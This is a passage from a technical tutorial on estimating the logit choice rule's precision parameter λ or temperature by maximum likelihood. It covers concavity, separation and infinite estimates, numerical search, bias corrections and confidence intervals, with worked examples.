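Multiplying out gives 0.4x² − 0.6x − 1.6 = 0, whose positive solution is x ≈ 2.886. The estimate is therefore λ̂ = log x ≈ 1.06 per point, or a temperature of T̂ ≈ 0.94 points. At this λ the rule gives the three actions probabilities of 68.2%, 23.6% and 8.2%, close to the observed shares of 70%, 20% and 10%.

The log-likelihood in this example is 16λ − 10 log(exp(2λ) + exp(λ) + 1), so the choices affect it only through their total of 16 points. An agent that took the best action eight times and the worst twice would also have 16 points, as would one that took the best action six times and the middle one four times. All three agents therefore have the same log-likelihood at every λ and the same estimate of λ.

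*The Well-Tempered Classifier* derives an equivalent condition. For any nonzero λ, the slope is zero exactly when the average of −log P over the observed choices equals the average the model predicts, which is the entropy of its choice probabilities. In the example both are 0.807. The maximum log-likelihood, −8.07, is minus ten times this entropy. We therefore can't use it to judge whether the logit rule describes the agent well, because the agent that never took the middle action has the same maximum.

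### The same curve plotted against temperature

It may seem natural to search for T̂ directly, but the log-likelihood is not concave in T. Since λ = 1/T, a small increase in T changes λ at the rate −λ². By the chain rule, the slope with respect to T is −λ²ℓ′, and the second derivative is

d²ℓ/dT² = λ³(λℓ″ + 2ℓ′),

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are still derivatives with respect to λ. Suppose λ̂ is finite and positive. Then ℓ′ is positive at λ = 0, because the log-likelihood has to climb from there to its peak. As T grows, λ approaches zero and the term λℓ″ vanishes, while 2ℓ′ stays positive. The curve must therefore bend upwards at high temperatures.

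We can also see without calculus that the log-likelihood is not concave in the temperature. As the temperature rises, the model's choices become more random, so the log-likelihood approaches its value at λ = 0, which is −10.99 in the example. To the right of its peak, the curve falls and then levels off towards this value. A concave curve cannot level off after falling, because once it starts to fall it must keep falling at least as steeply.

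For the agent with 16 points the bend changes direction at T ≈ 1.48, not far above the estimate of 0.94:

| λ | T | log-likelihood | slope in λ | curvature in λ | curvature in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | −9.69 | 4.35 | −6.46 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −8.80 | 2.80 | −5.90 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | −8.08 | 0.25 | −4.24 | −3.75 |
| 1.06 | 0.94 | −8.07 | 0 | −4.04 | −5.09 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −9.43 | −2.51 | −1.59 | −65.5 |

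Replacing λ by 1/T relabels the horizontal axis and reverses its direction but does not change the heights of the curve, so the log-likelihood still has a single peak, now at T̂ = 1/λ̂. A method that only compares heights or checks the sign of the slope will find the peak on either scale.

Newton's method uses the curvature as well. It fits a parabola with the same slope and curvature as the log-likelihood at the current point and jumps to where the parabola turns. If the log-likelihood bends upwards at the current point, the parabola's turning point is a minimum, and the search moves away from the peak. Starting from T = 2 in the example, Newton's method goes to 4.1, 6.6 and 10.3, and then keeps increasing T by about half at every step. Starting from T = 1.4, where the curve bends downwards only slightly, it jumps to −2.8. If the search uses λ instead and starts from λ = 0.5, the equivalent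 of T = 2, it goes to 0.974, 1.057 and 1.060, which is practically at the peak.

Newton's method can also overshoot in λ. From λ = 3, where the log-likelihood is almost straight, the first step lands at −3.4. Concavity guarantees that each step starts off in the right direction, so a program can recover by shortening any step that lowers the log-likelihood. In T even the direction can be wrong. *VOLTA* accordingly defines its calibration problem in terms of temperature but relies on convexity in 1/T to find the answer. (It minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is convex where the log-likelihood is concave.)

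Some programs search over log λ to keep λ positive. The second derivative with respect to log λ is λ(ℓ′ + λℓ″), which is again positive near λ = 0 if λ̂ is positive. In the example, the curve bends upwards when λ is below about 0.49. If the agent did no better than random choice, the log-likelihood also keeps rising as log λ falls, so the search drifts towards minus infinity instead of returning an estimate of zero.

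Concavity is useful because the sum of concave functions is concave, so the observer can check the log-likelihood one decision at a time. A single peak would be enough to make the maximum unique, but checking that each decision's term has a single peak would not be enough, because the sum of two single-peaked functions can have two peaks.

### Several weights at once

In the conditional logit, the observer estimates the weights of all the attributes together. Write x(a) for the list of attributes of action a and β for the list of weights, with λ absorbed into them. The slope is now a list with one entry per weight. The second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, whose entry in row i and column j measures how the slope for weight i changes with weight j. The same calculation as before gives

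Hessian of ℓ = −Σₖ Cov_β(xₖ),

where Cov_β(xₖ) is the covariance matrix of the attributes when the agent chooses with weights β.

The log-likelihood ℓ is concave because its second derivative in any direction v is −Σₖ Var_β(v·xₖ), which is never positive. Here v·x is the sum of the attributes weighted by v. The second derivative is zero only if v·x is the same for every available action in every decision, so ℓ is strictly concave unless some weighted sum of the attributes never varies within a decision. This happens when an attribute, such as a traveller's age, is the same for all the actions, or when the differences between actions in one attribute are always proportional to their differences in another.

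Statisticians express this as a condition on the rank of a matrix. In each decision, they subtract the attributes of one action from those of each other action, and the differences from all the decisions form the columns of the matrix. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) proves that the log-likelihood is strictly concave if and only if this matrix has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. It also shows that the weights are identified under exactly the same condition.

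The concavity result applies to rankings as well as single choices. In the Plackett–Luce model, an agent ranks actions by making a logit choice of the best action, then another from those that remain, and so on. A ranking of m actions therefore adds m − 1 concave logit terms to the log-likelihood.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate what happens when the condition fails with a carmaker that wants to learn what buyers care about. One car has a price of 0.6 and a mileage of 0.2, and the other has a price of 1 and a mileage of 0.5, all on a normalised scale. Two buyers have incomes of 0.5 and 1, which multiply the weights on price and mileage. Weights of −1 on price and 8/3 on mileage imply that the two buyers prefer the first car with probabilities of 45% and 40%. Weights of 1 and 0 imply the same probabilities, but the first set means that buyers dislike high prices and the second that they like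 them. The carmaker cannot learn which set is right from more choices between these two cars, because the log-likelihood is flat along the line that joins the two sets. Adding a third car with a different trade-off between price and mileage would solve the problem.

Both attributes vary in this example, so checking that no attribute is constant, as an earlier published condition required, isn't enough. In practice, the rank condition is easy to meet when people and alternatives are varied. Zhao and colleagues found that random samples of ten people from a data set of sushi preferences very rarely violated it.

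Subtracting one action's attributes from those of the others is essential. Reverdy and Leonard's Theorem 1 also gives a condition on the attributes under which the estimation problem is convex, but their matrix sets the last option's attributes to zero without subtracting them from the others. The test is valid if the observer has already measured every attribute relative to the last option. Otherwise, ten options all worth 5 pass the test even though the log-likelihood is flat, and two options worth 0 and 5, listed in that order, fail it even though choices between them are informative. Reverdy and Leonard also assume that each option can add one to the rank, but a decision between m options can add at most m − 1. Estimating three weights from choices between two options therefore takes at least three decisions, whereas their count would allow two.

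More varied attributes don't help separate two parameters that always act through their product or ratio. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* gives an example, in which the fitted λ reflects a language model's sampling temperature as well as its preferences, because the temperature divides the model's internal scores before it picks a word. The experiments used a temperature of 1 throughout, and the paper notes that separating the two influences would require access to the scores.

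### When the scores are not linear in the parameter

The logit rule can also start from a score s(a; θ) that depends on the unknown parameters θ in any smooth way. Action a then has probability exp(s(a; θ)) / Σ exp(s(b; θ)). For known values the score is λu(a), and for the conditional logit it is β·x(a). The slope has the same form as before, as Bierlaire shows for any differentiable score: the derivative of the chosen action's score, minus the average of this derivative under the model. Differentiating again gives

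Hessian of ℓ = Σₖ [−Cov(∇sₖ) + ∇²sₖ(aₖ) − E(∇²sₖ)],

where ∇s is the list of first derivatives of the score, ∇²s is the table of its second derivatives, and the covariance and the average E use the model's choice probabilities at θ.

The covariance term bends the log-likelihood downwards, as before. The other two terms give the curvature of the chosen action's score minus the average curvature over the available actions. Both terms vanish if the scores are linear in θ, and they cancel if every score has the same curvature. Otherwise their difference can have either sign, depending on which action the agent chose. If it is positive and large enough, the log-likelihood bends upwards.

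Temperature is an example. The score is u/T, with first derivative −u/T² and second derivative 2u/T³. The formula then gives, for each decision,

−Var(u)/T⁴ + 2(u(a) − E(u))/T³,

which adds up to the λ³(λℓ″ + 2ℓ′) found earlier. The upward bend comes from decisions in which the agent obtained more than the model expects.

McFadden discusses models that replace the exponential in the logit rule with another increasing function F, so that the probability of an action is F(λu(a)) / Σ F(λu(b)). The score is then log F(λu), which is generally not linear in λ. Suppose F is the cumulative normal distribution and the agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0. The probability of the worse action is one half at λ = 0 and falls toward one third as λ grows, since F never exceeds 1. If the agent takes the worse action, the log-likelihood falls and then levels off, so it can't be concave. At λ = 1 the variance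 term contributes −0.02 to the second derivative and the curvature terms contribute +0.23, so the second derivative is positive. McFadden saw little gain in generality from such models and warned that losing concavity could require much more computation.

Choosing different parameters sometimes restores concavity. In the chess model of Regan and Haworth, a move with loss δ has weight exp(−(δ/s)^c). If the observer fixes c and makes the choice probabilities proportional to these weights, then (1/s)^c multiplies the known value −δ^c, and the log-likelihood is concave in (1/s)^c. If c is also unknown, the scores are no longer linear in the parameters and the proof does not apply. Reverdy and Leonard make a similar change for an agent that learns from rewards, with an unknown temperature T and learning rate α. The scores are linear in 1/T and α/T if the observer knows what the agent expected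 from each option before its last reward, but not if the observer knows only the agent's initial expectations, because the learning rate has affected every later expectation.

If the model is correct and the parameters are identified, then with a lot of data the log-likelihood is usually concave near the true θ, even when the scores are curved. At the true θ, the chosen action's score has, on average, the curvature that the model predicts, so the last two terms of the Hessian cancel on average and leave only the covariance term. Further away, the log-likelihood may curve upwards or have other peaks, so a search has to start reasonably close to the true θ.

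### Other kinds of noise

The logit rule is not the only one with a concave log-likelihood. In a random utility model with known values, one can divide the agent's utility by the size of the noise and write it as λu(a) + ζ(a), where the error ζ(a) has a fixed distribution. The agent takes action a if

λ(u(a) − u(b)) + ζ(a) − ζ(b) ≥ 0 for every other action b.

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, prove that the log-likelihood is concave in the actions' mean utilities if the logarithm of each error's density is concave. Here the means are λu(a), which are linear in λ, so the log-likelihood is also concave in λ. Their proof uses a theorem of András Prékopa. The inequalities above define a region with flat sides in the space of λ and the errors. For each λ, the probability of choosing a is the share of the errors' distribution that falls in this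 region. Prékopa's theorem implies that the logarithm of this share is concave in λ if the logarithm of the errors' joint density is concave.

Normal and Gumbel errors both satisfy this condition, and the errors for different actions may have different spreads as long as the observer knows them. The theorem also covers normal errors with known correlations, such as those for a red bus and a blue bus. As with the logit rule, the parameter has to be the inverse of the noise. With normal errors, the log-likelihood is concave in one over the standard deviation but not in the standard deviation itself.

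The log-likelihood therefore stays concave if the observer assumes normal errors, and the extra computation may be worthwhile. When Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted models to rankings from an election and a sushi survey, normal errors fitted better than Gumbel errors except when there was little data.

Errors with much heavier tails can break concavity. The introduction to the same paper includes the Cauchy distribution among the cases that its theorems cover, but the logarithm of the Cauchy density is not concave. In a choice between two actions whose values differ by d, suppose that the difference between the errors follows a Cauchy distribution, which gives the arctan model in McFadden's survey. The agent then takes the worse action with probability

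½ − arctan(λd)/π.

For large λ this is about 1/(πλd), so its logarithm falls like −log λ, more and more slowly. The logarithm is convex once λd exceeds about 0.43.

This can produce two peaks even in a small data set. Suppose an agent takes the better action ten times when the gap is 1 point, and the worse action once when the gap is 100 points. With Cauchy errors, the log-likelihood falls from −7.6 at λ = 0 to −9.9 at λ = 0.18, then climbs to −7.9 near λ = 3.2. An agent that chooses more or less at random therefore fits the data almost as well as a quite precise agent that made one freak mistake. With logit errors, a 100-point mistake is so improbable at any sizeable λ that this one decision outweighs the ten good ones, and the best non-negative estimate is zero. The logit log-likelihood has a single peak, but one extreme decision may determine where it is.

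The log-likelihood also stops being concave when the population mixes agents with different amounts of noise. Suppose half of the agents have one λ and half have another, and the observer does not know which agents are in which half. Suppose also that the best fit is 0.5 for the first half and 3 for the second, and that this fits better than any single λ shared by everyone. Swapping the two values leaves the likelihood unchanged, so 3 and 0.5 fit equally well. If the log-likelihood were concave, the midpoint, where everyone has λ = 1.75, would fit at least as well as these two, which contradicts the assumption that two different values fit better than one.

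## Checking that a finite estimate exists

A strictly concave function may have no maximum. For example, −exp(−λ) rises towards 0 as λ increases but never reaches it. Likewise, if an agent takes the best action in every decision, raising λ always makes those choices more probable, so the log-likelihood keeps rising and no finite λ̂ exists.

### The conditions for one parameter

The conditions follow from the slope of the log-likelihood, which is the value obtained minus the value the model expects. As λ grows without limit, the expected value in decision k rises to the largest value available, max uₖ. As λ goes to minus infinity, the model describes an agent that seeks out bad actions, and the expected value falls to min uₖ. The slope therefore has the limits

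ℓ′(∞) = Σₖ [uₖ(aₖ) − max uₖ] and ℓ′(−∞) = Σₖ [uₖ(aₖ) − min uₖ].

The first sum has no positive terms, so it is negative if at least one choice was not the best available, and zero otherwise. Similarly, the second sum is positive if at least one choice was not the worst available, and zero otherwise.

If at least one decision offered unequal values, the slope of the log-likelihood is strictly decreasing in λ. If its limit is negative as λ → ∞ and positive as λ → −∞, the slope crosses zero exactly once, at λ̂. If every choice was the best available, the slope approaches zero but stays positive, so the log-likelihood keeps increasing with λ. If every choice was the worst available, the log-likelihood keeps decreasing with λ. A finite maximum over all real λ therefore exists if and only if at least one observed choice was not the best available and at least one was not the worst.

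A single choice can meet both conditions. For example, if an agent chooses once among actions worth 2, 1 and 0 and takes the one worth 1, the estimate is finite, with λ̂ = 0. When every decision has only two actions, the observer needs to see at least one right choice and one wrong one.

The sign of the estimate depends on the slope at λ = 0, where the model chooses uniformly at random. The estimate is positive if and only if the agent's choices earned more in total than uniform random choice would earn on average. If they earned less, the log-likelihood falls everywhere to the right of zero, and the best estimate among non-negative values is 0. In the running example of ten decisions between actions worth 2, 1 and 0, random choice earns 10 points on average:

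| Points earned | λ̂ over all real λ | λ̂ restricted to λ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none (rises for ever) | none |
| 19 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0 | none (falls for ever) | 0 |

A slightly negative unrestricted estimate need not indicate a mistake, because an agent that chooses at random earns fewer than 10 points 42% of the time. A strongly negative estimate suggests that the observer has the values wrong, perhaps by scoring losses as gains.

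A finite estimate may depend on a single trivial mistake. Suppose the agent takes the best action in nine of these decisions, and in a tenth, between two actions, picks the one worth 0.01 points less. The estimate is then 7.46, but if the agent had picked the better action in the tenth decision too, there would be no finite estimate.

### What a perfect record shows

If all ten choices in the running example are the best ones, the log-likelihood is

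ℓ(λ) = −10 log(1 + exp(−λ) + exp(−2λ)).

The log-likelihood rises towards zero, and the probability of the record rises towards 1. The last column of the table gives the standard error that software would report if it stopped at that λ, which is one over the square root of the negative of the curvature.

| λ | Probability of ten best choices | Log-likelihood | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | −4.08 | 0.49 |
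| 2 | 24% | −1.43 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 93.5% | −0.068 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 99.95% | −0.00045 | 47 |
| 20 | practically 100% | −0.00000002 | 7,000 |

We cannot tell λ = 10 from λ = 20 with this record, but it is strong evidence against λ = 1. Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, finds a confidence bound by keeping every parameter value that gives the extreme result a probability of at least 5%. If p is the probability of the best action in one decision, solving p¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.741 and a lower bound of λ ≈ 1.29, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.29 to infinity.

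The usual likelihood interval, which keeps every λ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest value, would start at 1.72 instead. It would exclude values of λ at which a perfect record has a probability of almost 15%. As Geyer explains, that cutoff relies on a normal approximation, which fails when the result lies at the edge of what is possible.

More perfect decisions raise the bound slowly, and a hundred in a row give λ ≥ 3.52. Easy decisions, where the actions differ greatly in value, raise it especially little. If the three actions were worth 20, 10 and 0, ten best choices would give a bound of only λ ≥ 0.129. An observer who can design the task should therefore include decisions with small differences in value, where even a careful agent will sometimes make mistakes.

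Perfect records are common among precise agents. In the running example, an agent has a 24% chance of a perfect record if λ = 2 and an 83% chance if λ = 4. Even over a hundred decisions, an agent with λ = 4 has a 16% chance of making no mistakes. An experimenter who drops subjects without a finite estimate would therefore remove mostly the best decision-makers and underestimate the group's precision.

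### Separation when there are several weights

In the conditional logit, the observer does not know the weights in advance, and the agent's choices may all be optimal under some set of weights. Statisticians call this separation. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, distinguished three cases, which Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, state for choices between two options. The data are completely separated if some set of weights predicts every choice correctly. They are quasi-completely separated if some set never predicts a wrong choice but gives ties in some decisions. Otherwise they overlap, which is the only case in which a finite estimate exists.

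McFadden had given the corresponding condition for any number of options in 1974. Mugnier (2020), in *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, restates it and builds on it. Assume that the attributes vary enough for the log-likelihood to be strictly concave. A finite maximum then exists if and only if there is no nonzero direction v such that

v·xₖ(aₖ) ≥ v·xₖ(b) for every decision k and every available action b.

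This follows from the form of each decision's term in the log-likelihood, −log Σ exp(β·(xₖ(b) − xₖ(aₖ))). If such a v exists, moving β along it never increases any exponent and reduces at least one, so the log-likelihood rises from every starting point. If no such v exists, then in every direction some exponent grows without limit, so the log-likelihood eventually falls. A concave function that eventually falls in every direction has a maximum. With λ as the only weight, the directions are +1 and −1, and the condition reduces to the one about best and worst choices.

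Checking one attribute at a time can miss separation. Suppose a traveller pays 1 dollar extra to save ten minutes but refuses to pay 3 dollars extra to save ten minutes. The traveller chose the higher fare the first time and the longer trip the second, so neither attribute alone explains both choices, but any value of time between 10 and 30 cents a minute does. Maximizing the likelihood sends the weights on fare and time to infinity while their ratio approaches 20 cents a minute. The two choices therefore give some information about the traveller's tastes but no finite estimate of the noise.

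A finite estimate of K weights takes at least K + 1 choices between pairs of options, because if K choices have linearly independent attribute differences, some set of weights always predicts all of them. In practice it may take many more. Candès and Sur study large samples with normally distributed attributes. When the choices are coin flips unrelated to the attributes, a finite estimate almost certainly exists if there are fewer than half as many weights as choices, and almost certainly does not if there are more. The threshold is lower when choices are more predictable. In their simulations with 4,000 choices and one option chosen 90% of the time, the estimate existed in every run when the number of weights was less than 24% of the number of choices, and in no run when it was more than 28%.

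For a single λ, the observer can check the condition by comparing each chosen value with the highest and lowest values available. For several weights, the observer can search for a separating direction by linear programming, as Candès and Sur do, or by the quadratic program that Mugnier adapts from McFadden.

### How separation appears in software output

Many programs don't check whether a finite estimate exists. They increase the log-likelihood until it is nearly flat and report the parameter value at which they stopped, which depends on their tolerance settings. The signs that no finite estimate exists are a huge reported estimate, an even larger standard error and a log-likelihood that barely changes between steps. When choices are fully predictable, the log-likelihood is also close to zero.

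Mugnier shows this with artificial data on ten people who each choose between two options in three periods. The model is a logit with fixed effects, meaning that each person has an unknown leaning towards one option. To remove these leanings, the method takes as given how often each person chose the first option and models only when they chose it. Each person's possible "actions" are then the ways of arranging those choices over the three periods, and an arrangement's value is the sum of an observed variable x over the periods in which it places the first option.

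In these data people choose the first option exactly when x exceeds 0.5. Three people always make the same choice, so they contribute nothing. The other seven all have the arrangement with the highest total, which means they play perfectly. Stata's ordinary logit command detected that x predicted the outcome perfectly. Its fixed-effects command, clogit, failed to detect this and returned a coefficient of 591.8 with a standard error of 855 million. The reported log-likelihood was a tiny positive number, which must be rounding error because no probability exceeds 1.

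Software can also report a less extreme number when the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) estimates the strengths of basketball teams from 262 games, using a logit model in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in strength. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so their maximum likelihood estimate was minus infinity. R's standard fitting function put their strength at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. A test that divides the estimate by its standard error would give no evidence of a difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

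Software warnings don't reliably show whether a finite estimate exists. Geyer found that the same R function gives both false alarms and false reassurance, and SAS's *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* states that the company's logistic procedure doesn't check for existence in conditional logistic regression. A large data set doesn't guarantee a finite estimate either. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a model with 37 explanatory variables and about 5.5 million observations. According to *Get me out of this hole* (Hess, Bunch and Daly, 2025), a common cause of infinite estimates is a weight that applies only to a subgroup whose members never choose a particular alternative.

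### Small-sample bias

Finite estimates tend to be too far from zero in small samples. Reverdy and Leonard simulated an agent with λ = 4 choosing among ten options whose values they drew from a standard normal distribution. They repeated the simulation 100 times and estimated λ from the first n choices of each run. The average estimate was above 4 when n was below about 50. Beyond 100 choices, the spread of the estimates closely matched the normal approximation.

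The bias arises because good luck raises the estimate more than equally bad luck lowers it, not, as they say, because the model is more likely to pick options of higher value. The estimation method already allows for that, since at the true λ the value obtained equals the expected value on average. In the running example, an agent with 16 points has λ̂ = 1.06. Three more points would raise the estimate by 1.32, to 2.38, while three fewer would lower it by only 0.59, to 0.47.

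The leading term in a standard expansion of the bias is about 0.1 for this agent and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of decisions, to about 0.01 after a hundred. The exact average of the estimate is infinite for any number of decisions, because a perfect record always has nonzero probability. Any simulated average for very short records therefore depends on what the program returned for the perfect ones.

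### What the remedies assume

The observer can always get a finite estimate by adding an assumption. The table shows the estimates under several such assumptions for the agent with a perfect record and the agent with 16 points.

| Method | 20 points | 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | none | 1.06 |
| Exponential prior, mean 1 | 2.38 | 0.83 |
| Exponential prior, mean 10 | 4.61 | 1.04 |
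| Firth's penalty | 2.98 | 0.96 |
| Upper bound of 5 | 5 | 1.06 |
| One λ for both agents | 1.72 | 1.72 |

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the observer believes about λ before seeing the choices. Reverdy and Leonard add its logarithm to the log-likelihood and maximise the sum. An exponential prior with mean m adds −λ/m plus a constant, which keeps the sum concave and has the same effect on the estimate as subtracting 1/m points from the agent's total. With m = 1, the estimate for the perfect agent equals the maximum likelihood estimate for an agent with 19 points.

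Switching between the two exponential priors changes the estimate much less for the agent with 16 points than for the perfect agent, whose estimate nearly doubles from 2.38 to 4.61. The prior's mean has the same unit as λ, so an observer who switches from dollars to cents has to convert it too. *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* uses a normal prior with parameters 1 and 5, cut off at zero, for the average λ of its participants. This prior makes sense only on the value scale of that paper's task.

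Firth's penalty doesn't require choosing a scale. It adds half the logarithm of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. For a single λ, this information is Σ Var_λ(uₖ), the log-likelihood's curvature with its sign reversed. As λ goes to plus or minus infinity, every variance shrinks to zero and the penalty goes to minus infinity. The log-likelihood can't exceed zero, so the penalized log-likelihood reaches its maximum at a finite λ whenever at least one decision has options of unequal value. Changing the unit of value only adds a constant to the penalty, so the estimate rescales to match the new unit. According to *Firth bias reduction*, in the documentation for the mclogit software, the penalty also removes the leading term of the bias, and the remaining bias shrinks as the inverse square of the number of observations.

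Kosmidis and Firth prove that for choices between two options, the penalised estimates are always finite and the penalty pulls the probabilities towards one half. With more options, the penalty does not always pull them towards random choice. If one action is worth 1 and nine are worth 0, the variance is greatest at λ = 2.20, where the agent takes the good action half the time, so the penalty pulls the estimate of λ towards 2.20.

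Intervals around the penalised estimate can also be misleading. With ten decisions, the largest possible estimate in the running example is 2.98, with a standard error of 1.34, so the usual 95% interval never extends beyond about 5.6. If the agent's true λ is 6, the interval misses it whatever the agent does. Kosmidis and Firth point out that this problem arises in every such model, because there are only finitely many possible data sets. For a perfect record, the one-sided bound of 1.29 is less misleading.

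Setting an upper bound on λ means assuming that no agent is more precise than the bound. The perfect agent's estimate is then the bound itself, so if the bound is 5, a reader may mistake "λ̂ = 5" for a measurement. The bound doesn't affect estimates well below it, so it doesn't correct their bias.

Another common fix is to drop the attribute that causes separation, but Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin point out in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) that this changes what the other weights mean. They prefer to set aside only the observations that the model predicts perfectly and to estimate the remaining weights from the other observations. In a clinical trial that Geyer analyses, for example, two of the five centres had no successes under either treatment, and the other three were enough to estimate the effect of the drug. If λ is the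 only parameter and the agent always chose optimally, this approach leaves no decisions that help estimate λ.

Pooling uses data from other agents. The simplest version assumes that everyone has the same λ, so one person's mistake rules out an infinite estimate for the group. *Using Firth's method for model estimation and market segmentation* combines pooling with Firth's penalty and finds negligible bias for groups of six or more respondents. For individual respondents, the bias is small if each makes enough choices.

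A hierarchical model makes the weaker assumption that the agents' values of λ come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the group and uses as a prior for each agent. *Impaired Adaptive Learning in Chronic Pain Contributes to Apathy* fits choice data this way. Its starting prior for log λ is normal with mean 0 and variance 6.25, which puts 95% of the probability for λ between about 0.007 and 134, and the group's choices then narrow it. Individual estimates move towards the group average, especially for agents whose own choices carry little information about λ, such as an agent with a perfect record, whose choices put no upper limit on λ. If the group includes a few exceptionally precise agents, the model will tend to underestimate their λ.

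## Computing the estimate and its uncertainty

The slope of the log-likelihood, ℓ′(λ), falls as λ increases, and the estimate is the point where it crosses zero. Newton's method usually finds this point in a few steps. Each step is

new λ = λ + ℓ′(λ) / Σₖ Var_λ(uₖ).

In the running example, with ten decisions between actions worth 2, 1 and 0, the slope at λ = 0 is the 16 points the agent obtained minus the 10 expected from random choice, or 6. The variance at λ = 0 is 2/3 per decision, or 6.67 in total, so the first step gives λ = 6/6.67 = 0.90. The next two steps give 1.05 and 1.06, and later steps change only the fourth decimal place.

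### A search that cannot run away

Newton's method can fail even when it starts from zero. Suppose each of ten decisions offers one action worth 1 and nine worth 0, and the agent takes the good action nine times. The estimate is log 81 ≈ 4.39, but the first step from zero overshoots to 8.9. At that λ the model gives the good action a probability close to 1, so the variance is close to zero. Newton's method divides the gradient by this variance, so the second step lands at −71.

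The remedy is to keep the estimate between two values of λ, one where the slope is positive and one where it is negative. The slope only decreases as λ increases, so its root must lie between them. The following procedure is safe.

1. Check that a finite estimate exists, and compute ℓ′(0), the value obtained minus the average value of random choice. If it is zero or negative and λ cannot be negative, return 0.
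2. Otherwise, make 0 the lower end of the bracket and try the first Newton step as the upper end. As long as the slope there is still positive, make that point the lower end and double the upper one.
3. Start from the end where the slope is closer to zero and take a Newton step. If it lands outside the bracket, or if the previous step failed to halve the size of the slope, go to the midpoint of the bracket instead.
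4. Compute the slope at the new point, which becomes the lower end if the slope is positive and the upper end if it is negative.
5. Repeat from the new point until the Newton step is smaller than, say, a thousandth of the standard error.

In the ten-action example, the bracket runs from 0 to 8.9. The procedure rejects the step to −71, goes to the midpoint at 4.44 and reaches 4.39 one step later. If ℓ′(0) is negative and the observer allows negative values of λ, the observer can reverse the sign of every action value, run the same search and reverse the sign of the answer.

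The exponentials need some care as well. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, exp(λu) overflows once λu exceeds about 709. Chess scores can easily get there: if the observer codes a forced mate as 10,000 centipawns, a player with a temperature of 10 centipawns has λu = 1,000. The solution is to subtract the largest score, M = max λu(b), before taking exponentials:

log Σ exp(λu(b)) = M + log Σ exp(λu(b) − M).

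The largest exponential is now 1, so the sum lies between 1 and the number of actions. The exponentials for very bad actions may round to zero, which does no harm. The observer can compute the choice probabilities from the same shifted exponentials. For the variance, averaging the squared distances from the mean is safer than subtracting the squared mean from the mean square, because the subtraction loses precision when the values are large and close together.

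Reverdy and Leonard instead used a general-purpose quasi-Newton routine, which builds up its own approximation of the curvature from the slopes it has seen.

### The standard error

The variances that set the length of each Newton step also give the standard error. Suppose that the choices are independent and follow the logit rule with a true parameter λ₀. At λ₀, the slope of the log-likelihood is a sum of differences between obtained and expected values. Its average is zero, and its variance is

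I(λ₀) = Σₖ Var_λ₀(uₖ).

This is the Fisher information. It is also the rate at which the slope falls at λ₀. If λ̂ is close to λ₀, we can treat the slope as a straight line between them:

0 = ℓ′(λ̂) ≈ ℓ′(λ₀) − I(λ₀)(λ̂ − λ₀).

The error λ̂ − λ₀ is therefore about ℓ′(λ₀)/I(λ₀), which has variance I/I² = 1/I. Putting the estimate in place of the unknown λ₀ gives

standard error of λ̂ ≈ 1/√(Σₖ Var_λ̂(uₖ)).

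In the running example, the variance is 0.404 per decision, so the information from all ten decisions is 4.04. The standard error is therefore 0.50, almost half the estimate of 1.06, which is typical of such a short record. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) derives the matrix version of the information for an expert who chooses among several items with several attributes. In both versions, information from independent choices adds up, so halving the standard error takes four times as many similar decisions.

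Reverdy and Leonard point out that the estimator is efficient, meaning that no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance. This result holds for large samples and depends on the model being correct.

The formula also assumes that choices are independent, which is doubtful when many people each make many choices. If some people are more precise than others, one person's choices tend to deviate in the same direction from what the common λ̂ predicts, and the formula understates the standard error. A simple correction uses s_g, the sum over person g's choices of the obtained value minus the expected value at λ̂. The corrected standard error is √(Σ s_g²)/I, which is reliable only with at least a few dozen people.

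### Intervals for λ and for the temperature

The Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.08 to 2.04 for the running example. It approximates the log-likelihood as a parabola, although the true curve falls more slowly to the right of its peak than to the left.

The likelihood-ratio interval contains every λ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This cutoff is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here the interval runs from 0.19 to 2.21, further to the right than the Wald interval. An observer can find its ends by bisection on each side of λ̂.

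Many readers will want the temperature T = 1/λ instead. The delta method approximates this function by a straight line at λ̂, where its slope is −1/λ̂², so

standard error of T̂ ≈ (standard error of λ̂)/λ̂².

Here T̂ is 0.94 and its standard error is 0.50/1.06² = 0.44. The relative error is 47% on both scales, but the resulting intervals are very different:

| Method | 95% interval for λ | 95% interval for T |
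|---|---|---|
| Wald, computed in λ | 0.08 to 2.04 | 0.49 to 11.8 |
| Wald, computed in T (delta method) | 0.55 to 13.3 | 0.08 to 1.81 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.19 to 2.21 | 0.45 to 5.4 |
| Exact | 0.08 to 2.34 | 0.43 to 12.2 |

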